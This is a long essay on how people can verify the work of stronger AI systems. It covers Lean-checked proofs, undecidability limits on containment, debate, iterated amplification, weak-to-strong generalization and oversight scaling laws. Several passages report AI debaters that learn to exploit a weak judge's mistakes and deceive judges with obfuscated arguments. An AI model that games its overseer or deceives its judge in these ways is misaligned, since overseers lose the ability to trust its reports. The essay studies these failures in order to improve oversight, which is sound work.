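In one of its October manuscripts, OpenAI claimed that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the stronger claim that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. If the hypothesis is true, so is the October claim, but OpenAI's argument could still be unsound.

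Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after he released it, Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, declared it correct in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. They had checked that:

- the statement of the hypothesis was right;
- the code compiled without errors;
- the theorem it proved was exactly that statement;
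- several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

The statement was already in Mathlib, so the delegate had not supplied its own version of the question. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). One checker, Nanoda, had missed the false Collatz proof, but two others came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume that set theory is sound, much as an agent facing the Löbian obstacle must rely on a stronger theory than its successor's.

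Few mathematical results have been checked so thoroughly so soon, yet hardly anyone understood the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he had not mastered the mathematics around it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says nobody can tell yet whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere, which was one of the things they had hoped for. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

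Two other OpenAI results show how a Lean proof can fail to support the claim that people take it to support. In September the company released a written solution and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that one estimate in the written version was stronger than the estimate in Lean, so the Lean proof did not guarantee that the written one was correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument.

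In the other case, the dispute is about the statement. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind unless the solver also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, every line of the Lean proof could be valid without answering that part of the prize question. A planner who reads only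 the statement therefore has to read it very carefully, which in a subject like this may take years of training.

### Christiano and Wentworth

Most questions outside mathematics have no exact statement to check. Paul Christiano nevertheless thinks that people in most fields, including research, can judge work much more easily than they can produce it. He said so in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could tell whether an AI's alignment research was good. If Christiano is right, a planner could use ideas she would never have had herself.

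John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, answered this view later that year in a post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people got the idea from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Those researchers mean problems in a class called NP, which they defined to include only problems whose answers are easy to check. Wentworth gives an example outside NP. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

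He and Christiano had already argued over a more ordinary example, the portable air conditioner with one hose. The machine uses air from the room to carry heat outdoors. Warm air then leaks into the building to replace it, which a second hose would prevent. Wentworth argued that such machines sell well because buyers feel the cool air in front of them and do not know to look for the leak. Christiano thought that the loss was smaller than Wentworth supposed, and that a buyer might sensibly accept it to get a cheaper or more convenient machine.

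Wentworth's example about programs is correct, but a planner does not have to judge every program. She can ask the delegate for a program and a proof that it stops, and refuse any program without one. This makes checking easy again, although she will reject some good programs because the delegate could not supply a proof. So the question for her is whether good answers can come with evidence she can assess.

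Someone who could not have designed a car or a medicine can often still check it by trying it or running a trial, and Christiano seems right about such cases. Wentworth's worry applies more to research on controlling a superintelligence, where the decisive test might come only once and a clever argument might hide the fault. The October manuscripts give Wentworth's view some support. They contain precise claims in a field with strict standards, yet experts could not easily judge those without a Lean proof.

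### Programs that no checker can judge

Some writers go further and argue that checking whether an advanced AI is safe is mathematically impossible. They usually begin with a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The same reasoning works for a property such as "never deletes the accounts":

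1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete the accounts.
2. Take any program *M*, and write a new program that runs a sealed simulation of *M* and deletes the accounts if the simulation stops.
3. The new program deletes the accounts exactly when *M* stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

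Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors apply this argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Their program harms people instead of deleting the accounts. They conclude that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would cause harm, so none can contain every dangerous program while letting every harmless one run. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can always determine whether a program is superintelligent.

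Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds results about finite machines and about machines that rewrite themselves. Real computers have limited memory, but we can't avoid Rice's theorem by checking all finite cases, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. A single finite machine can always be checked in principle, but the check may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita also shows that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that people can guarantee lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that a supervisor able to audit a general AI would be just as hard to verify.

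All these theorems concern a checker that must handle any program it is given. Engineers can instead choose a design that makes the property easy to prove, as Deep Blue's programmers did by having it choose only among legal moves. Rice's theorem allows this because it covers what a program does, not how its code is written. For example, Gumbau Mezquita notes that a program can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. He also reports a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to build only finite systems that are certain to stop, which people could in principle check exhaustively. He objects that the guarantee would cover one system at one time, and the next modification may produce a different system.

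But engineers could also make a system reject any modification that does not come with a proof that the safety property still holds. The system would miss some safe improvements, but its behaviour could still change. The checker would not have to be as intelligent as the system, because the system would have to find the proof. A small program can check 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis without being good at mathematics. IP = PSPACE also weakens the objection that a finite machine takes too long to check. The problem of deciding whether a machine with limited memory will ever reach a forbidden state is in PSPACE, so a powerful enough prover could settle it for a weak verifier, even if the prover is unreliable.

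The undecidability theorems therefore rule out a universal safety checker, but they leave open the possibility of building a particular system with a proof that it is safe. Doing so is very hard for other reasons. Companies train today's AI systems instead of designing them to make proofs easy. A proof of safety would also need an exact definition of harming people, which nobody has written, whereas the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement that experts had examined.

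### Reviewing a language model's answer

A person who questions a chatbot about its answer acts a little like the verifier in an interactive proof. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such questioning justifies accepting the answer. The claim stays fixed throughout the conversation. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed to meet a standard she set beforehand, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds.

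Unlike the verifier in the classical theory, this person can make mistakes, and an honest model may fail to give her what she needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that she can still keep her chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, whatever strategy the model uses. For this, she needs to know how often each check could pass a false claim and how often she might carry it out wrongly. Their other main theorem is that her chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and she checks correctly.

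More checks therefore catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose she uses Freivalds' test and makes a slip that reverses the result in 2 per cent of tests. With seven tests, she would accept a wrong product at most about 1 per cent of the time and reject a correct one about 13 per cent of the time. With twenty, she would almost never accept a wrong product but would reject about a third of the correct ones.

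The kind of check matters even more than the number of checks. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser looks for conflicts in a schedule by checking its requirements at random. If the schedule violates only one of 100 requirements, each check has a 1 per cent chance of finding the violation. She would need 459 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 1 per cent, so she would do better to go through all 100 requirements in order. Freivalds' test needs so few checks because each one depends on the whole product, so a single wrong entry has an even chance of showing up each time.

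Asking the model to explain itself does not produce evidence under these rules, though it may help her decide what to check next. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer, and may be convincing even when the answer is wrong. Breaking an argument into steps does not always help people judge it. They cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined verdict was unreliable.

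Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method with people. In their simulations, a second language model played the verifier on two sets of difficult exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. It rejected most of the wrong answers the first model was told to defend. But a language model has no known limit on how often it will accept a false claim, so the simulations do not meet the theorems' conditions.

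Those conditions are also hard to meet for the questions that matter most to a planner. The claim has to be definitely true or false, and she needs a check with a known chance of exposing it if it is false. Nobody has such a check for "this plan will leave people better off". She can still question the delegate, but the delegate may steer her away from the plan's weak points. This is one reason researchers have proposed giving her a second AI system that tries to expose them.

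## Judging between stronger advisers who disagree

A patient who can't assess a surgeon's advice can consult a second surgeon and, if the two disagree, ask each what is wrong with the other's advice. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to compete in a similar exchange. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person who knows less than either system decides which one said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses.

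"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge had not thought of the passport, but she saw at once that it mattered. A planner who judges a debate therefore doesn't have to think of the objections to a plan herself, as long as she can recognise a good one.

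Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may give the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues intend the game mainly for training. If honest answers win debates, training should produce a system that gives honest answers even without a debate. All this depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### A dispute that ends with one number

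Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how a debate can settle a large question. In a small version, the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a whole range. Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. She has to split each disputed range in two and give a total for each part. Her opponent, Bob, then picks the part whose total he thinks is wrong.

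| Range in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 6 |
| 51–63 | 4 | 3 |
| 51–57 | 2 | 1 |
| 51–54 | 2 | 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 17, and declares Bob the winner. Alice's totals had to add up at every split, so one of the two parts always contained an error. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob could not have won, whichever range he disputed. The debate takes seven splits for numbers up to 100 and 30 for numbers up to a billion, and the judge tests one number in either case.

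To state the general result, let *H* be the judge's verdict on a question *q* after the statements *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on, with 1 meaning yes. If Alice argues for yes and both sides play perfectly, she wins exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

In words, Alice can choose each statement in light of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the judge ends up saying yes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any question in PSPACE, there is a judge for whom Alice can do this exactly when the true answer is yes. The judge needs only *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and the number of statements is limited in the same way. A judge who checks one system's answer without a debate can settle only questions in NP.

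A single unlimited prover can also settle every question in PSPACE, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. In the method behind that theorem, the verifier replaces a variable that was supposed to be 0 or 1 with a number such as 10. She can do this with a formula, but not with a person's opinion of whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails when the answer depends on judgements that nobody can write as a formula, and they show that two competing provers can get round this.

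Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and each claimed a different digit, one of them falsely. They took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, which had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9 per cent of the pictures. In many of the pictures where the dishonest program won, it had claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules allowed only pixels with ink on them, so an honest program could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

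### An error that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which part contained the error because the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where.

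They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. No one is known to have factored it, but a quick test shows that it is not prime. Suppose, adapting their example slightly, that Alice says it is prime and supports this with two claims, that no prime below some number *X* divides it and that no prime between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048 does. She chooses *X* so that the smaller factor is about equally likely to be above or below it. Bob knows that one claim is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is. If Alice keeps splitting each range in two, she has 1,024 claims after ten rounds. Exactly one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

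A correct proof with 1,024 steps would look almost the same to the judge. Every step she checked would be right, and a dishonest critic could still insist there was a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano think the judge could learn to dismiss this argument, because Bob could explain that finding factors is far harder than testing whether a number is prime. The judge had no such easy answer in the physics debates. A dishonest debater would repeatedly choose a supporting claim that was probably true if his answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After enough of these, he was either defending something true or had assumed so many false things that he could argue for almost anything. Honest arguments were long too. In two examples, the honest side had made about 30 claims with less than half the argument filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99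 per cent confident to favour the honest side on a single claim.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions whose whole argument the debaters could write out and check. This removes much of the benefit people could expect from the PSPACE theorem, since debate was supposed to work for arguments too long for anyone to write out.

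### Two attempted repairs

*Doubly-efficient debate*, a method Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, works within this limit. Alice writes out her reasoning in full, Bob looks for a faulty step, and the judge examines only the step in dispute. Bob can find the error with a reasonable amount of work because he can see the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in a suitable formal model, an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against a liar with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person could help train a system to write legal contracts while reading only a few sentences of each one.

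The method assumes that the system can write out its reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice. An AI may reach a conclusion in a few steps that make sense to another AI, while the version people could check is far too long to produce.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that is meant to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her argument into claims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each claim a probability and does not have to find a false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

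In the factoring example, Bob might give each of the 1,024 claims a probability of 1,023/1,024. Alice cannot reliably show that any of these figures is wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. The chances of error add up to 1, so Bob's figures don't support Alice's conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover. But an honest prover is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims would not overturn the conclusion. A correct argument that needs all 1,024 of its steps may fail this test, since the estimator can doubt each step a little. The prover would do better with overlapping evidence. For example, if she has written a program, she can offer many tests of it, so that her case does not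 depend on any single test.

The method therefore rejects some good arguments to avoid accepting bad ones, which is the safer kind of mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust an argument anyway if it depends on the exact strength of many uncertain claims. That is reasonable, but arguments for plans often do. If a plan has 50 steps and fails when any one of them fails, its supporters may have no stable argument for it even if it would work. An early version of the theorem also defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the paper's writers found and corrected the mistake.

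### When people judge the debates

In the first successful debate experiments with language models, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this situation. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. These results are compatible because debaters can quote a text to a judge who hasn't seen it, but quoting doesn't help a judge who has the text and can't understand it.

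In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people without giving the debaters a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the basic version, each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Other participants questioned an AI *consultant*, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

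Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, but did not really change among those who had a consultant, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than these figures suggest. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups of that size a final difference of nine points could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50 per cent, so it had more room to improve. In a further group, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after people read debates and before they discussed them with each other. This also suggests that debate helps, although the rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

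Carro and colleagues also suggest that people applied what they learned to related questions. In their test of this, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also found that people who were at least 85 per cent confident after reading a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, though they made up only about 28 per cent of the judges. A planner could accept verdicts only from such people and leave the other questions open. She could also ask several people to vote. When the researchers grouped the answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it made no difference.

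Language models did less well as judges. When not told to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had little to gain because they had probably learned most of the facts already. That doesn't explain why Gemma did worse with both sides' arguments than with neither. Gemma was by far the weaker party, so its result is closer to the case a planner should worry about.

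Other studies from 2026 suggest that the results depend on how strong the debaters are relative to the judge. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI consultants resolve their disagreement step by step and give the judge a conclusion they both accept. For one pair of consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this format on average, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse.

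Weak judges may well find an agreed conclusion easier to check than an argument between two clever opponents. But the planner then loses the protection of having each adviser challenge the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems for honesty but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

Carro and colleagues also describe two experiments that used debate in training, as Irving and colleagues had intended. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made the debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, systems trained by debate gamed their reward less than systems trained on ordinary AI feedback.

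### Persuading without informing

A debater wins by convincing the judge, so debate might train systems to be persuasive instead of honest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive these systems already are. In four experiments, AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, an AI increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, with both measured against people who had an unrelated conversation.

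The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mostly because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims.

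The people being persuaded could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were false. They also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones.

These conversations differed from a debate because each person heard from only one persuader, with no opponent to object, and many of the policy questions had no agreed right answer. A word limit like the one Carro and colleagues set should stop a debater from winning just by saying more. If both systems are equally persuasive, their skill may cancel out.

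It cancels out only if honesty gives one side some further advantage. If Bob says one of Alice's claims is false, he is making another claim, which the judge may be no better at assessing. In the debate about primes, the judge did not have to decide who sounded more convincing, because she could divide 51 by 3. The participants in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had no such check. They read the arguments and chose the statement they believed. The experiment therefore measured how well people judge a short exchange of arguments, which is harder than the judge's task in the theorem.

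Even a judge who examines one small claim has to be reliable on whichever claim a liar chooses, so a high average score is not enough. Suppose she is right about 99 per cent of such claims, and a liar can choose among 1,000 to rest his case on. She will be wrong on about ten, and a skilled liar will try to steer the debate towards one of them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only average performance, because their debaters had to defend statements chosen in advance.

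### Disputes in concepts the judge does not have

Irving and colleagues ask whether a judge could settle a dispute about a proof in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. In their example, the two sides agree on three statements: that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice says the proof's first mistake is the next statement, that this free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth statement follows from the other three. Alice can't deny any of those three, because she has said the first mistake comes after them, so the judge can rule against her.

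This works because the disputed step depends only on the form of the argument. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and note that people often reason with concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to formal rules. To use such a concept, a debater would first have to convince the judge that it was sound, which may be impossible. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty in physics. An expert may be right to be 90 per cent sure of an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano doubt that debate can do much to test such knowledge.

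Irving and colleagues would therefore let a debater win by showing that the debate can't settle the question. This is better than a wrong verdict, but the judge has to decide whether a plea of ignorance is justified or just an excuse. People will notice that debate has become useless if the systems plead ignorance all the time, but they may miss a single case in which an answer existed and the other side failed to show it.

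No experiment described here tests a judge who lacks the concepts used to state the dispute. Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues did not know the facts about supersonic airliners, but they knew what an airliner was. Carro and colleagues say that their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, and that answering them did not require long chains of reasoning.

A judge's ability to settle a dispute probably depends heavily on whether it has a consequence the judge can observe. Suppose two engineers disagree in front of the eleventh-century household about whether the air conditioner will work. They could trace their disagreement to whether squeezing air makes it hot. One of them could then build a hand pump and let the household feel the barrel get warm. The household would have settled one step of the dispute and learned a new concept.

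Conitzer's ants are in a worse position when the Council tells them that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Even if a second council disagreed and the two argued in simple terms, it is hard to think of a smaller question they could narrow the dispute to that an ant could check.

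## Supervising stronger systems in stages

A planner who can't judge a very capable system may still be able to judge one slightly more capable than she is. If she finds it trustworthy, it can help her judge a stronger one, and each system can help with the next, so she would never have to supervise the last one alone. AI researchers call this *bootstrapping*. Many methods of *scalable oversight*, which are meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems, rely on some version of it.

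### Splitting a question among copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks too large for any person to do or judge alone. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgement may be poor, and it would take ten years to see how a design worked out. But she could ask which design serves more people, what each would cost and what might go wrong. She could then split the cost question into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs from them.

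Iterated amplification trains an AI in a loop:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI learns to give that answer directly, without any splitting.
5. The person starts again with the improved AI as her helper.

At first the AI answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. She can then use it to answer slightly harder questions, and it learns to answer those too. As long as the person working with several copies of the AI does better than a single copy, the AI has better answers to imitate. If each question splits into five, ten levels produce nearly ten million small questions, far more than one person could answer.

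The person's values enter through the questions she asks and how she weighs the replies, for example when she decides how much risk to accept for a cheaper railway. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to learn these values while it learns the skills, and nobody gives it a separate score for good answers.

They tested the loop on five small computing problems. In one, each of the 64 items on a list points to an item on the same list, and the AI has to find where a given number of jumps leads. An AI that can follow 20 jumps can learn to follow 40 by finding where the first 20 lead and then where 20 more lead from there. The loop solved all five problems almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, although it took about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop needed 6,000 to 24,000 requests for help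 with splitting a question.

A short program split the problems in these tests, so the tests show only that the loop can work when someone knows how to split the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't show whether people could split real problems.

Some problems may not split into parts that a weaker mind can handle. Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting can work even if it is very inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the AI can still learn from their work. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these disadvantages.

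This answers the worry about waste, but the person must also know which smaller questions to ask. The eleventh-century household might ask how to bring more river water to the room, but it would not ask what happens to a fluid when someone compresses it. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated AI could eventually suggest the questions itself. But the household would then depend on the AI to decide what mattered and could not tell whether the AI had left something out.

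Errors can also build up from one level to the next. Suppose each answer depends on five smaller ones and is wrong if any of them is wrong. If the AI gets 99 per cent of the simplest questions right, its accuracy will fall to 95 per cent at the next level, then 78 per cent, then 28 per cent. The person can catch some errors by asking overlapping questions and comparing the replies. In the experiments, the program that did the splitting gave no answer when the replies contradicted each other. But copies of one AI may all make the same mistake, and comparing their replies won't reveal it.

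### Learning from a weaker teacher

Iterated amplification is meant to give the AI better supervision. A planner could instead accept that her supervision will contain mistakes and hope that a stronger system learns what she meant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained a much larger model on the small model's answers to a set of questions, including the wrong answers.

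One might expect the larger model to learn the mistakes. But it had already learned a great deal from reading text, so the answers might only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues measured its success by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's score}}.$$

The *ceiling* is the score the student would get if it were trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap.

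Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but the largest student recovered a median of only about 25 per cent when trained by the smallest teacher. That median rose to nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher.

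On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40 per cent from teachers only a little smaller than themselves. Burns and colleagues therefore tried training in stages, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one, and the largest students did substantially better. This is direct evidence that several short steps can work better than one long one. However, stages helped only slightly on the language questions, and did not help models predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

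Predicting people's preferences was also the task on which students did worst, usually recovering only about 10 per cent of the gap. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave as people want.

Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned to imitate the teacher too closely. They warned that this problem could be worse with a superhuman AI, which would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, errors included. Their students had also been trained on text by people who could already do the tasks well, but nobody has written text that shows superhuman ability.

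When nobody can answer the questions, a planner also can't calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered, because she doesn't know the ceiling. Rewarding a student for trusting its own judgement helps only if that judgement is good. If the student's aims differed from the planner's, the same reward might make it more confident in pursuing them.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a later attempt with newer models. Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000. On new kinds of task, the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in programming. It made no statistically significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with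 Anthropic's full training system.

Anthropic tried only one method at that scale and scored it in a simple way, so the failure doesn't show that the approach can't work there. But the results support both main conclusions from 2023. A weak teacher can bring out much more ability than it has, and a method that does this well for one task or model may not for another.

### When more stages help

If every stage of a chain has to succeed, adding a stage creates another chance to fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate when the extra stage is worth it. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system that is trying to evade it. Each has an Elo rating for that contest, so the difference between their ratings gives the chance that the overseer wins. If the overseer at stage *j* has rating *G*<sub>j</sub> and the system has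 rating *H*<sub>j</sub>, a chain of *n* stages succeeds with probability

$$p=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}.$$

Engels and colleagues assume that a system's rating in the contest rises in a straight line with its general ability, except at the extremes. A system with too little ability can't play at all, and one that already plays perfectly gains nothing from more ability.

Suppose one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill, both for overseers and for the systems they oversee. The final system has 500 points more general ability than the first overseer, but is only 300 points better at evading oversight than that overseer is at catching it. An overseer would therefore be 200 points ahead of a system with the same general ability. If the planner divides the chain into *n* equal stages, each system has 500/*n* points more general ability than its overseer, and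 its lead in the contest is

$$\frac{500}{n}-200.$$

| Number of stages | System's lead at each stage | Chance that one stage succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Two stages are best here, but only slightly better than one. However short the steps are, the overseer is never more than 200 points ahead, so its chance of winning each contest is at most 76 per cent. A long enough chain will therefore almost certainly fail somewhere.

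Stages help much more when the overseer has a larger advantage over an equally able system. Suppose this advantage is 1,000 points, and the final system has 2,000 points more general ability than the first overseer. A single stage would succeed 0.3 per cent of the time, but ten stages would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. If the system has the advantage when both are equally able, the calculations suggest a single stage is best, though it will probably fail. A planner should therefore look for kinds of oversight that strongly favour the overseer, as Freivalds' test does, before deciding how many stages to use.

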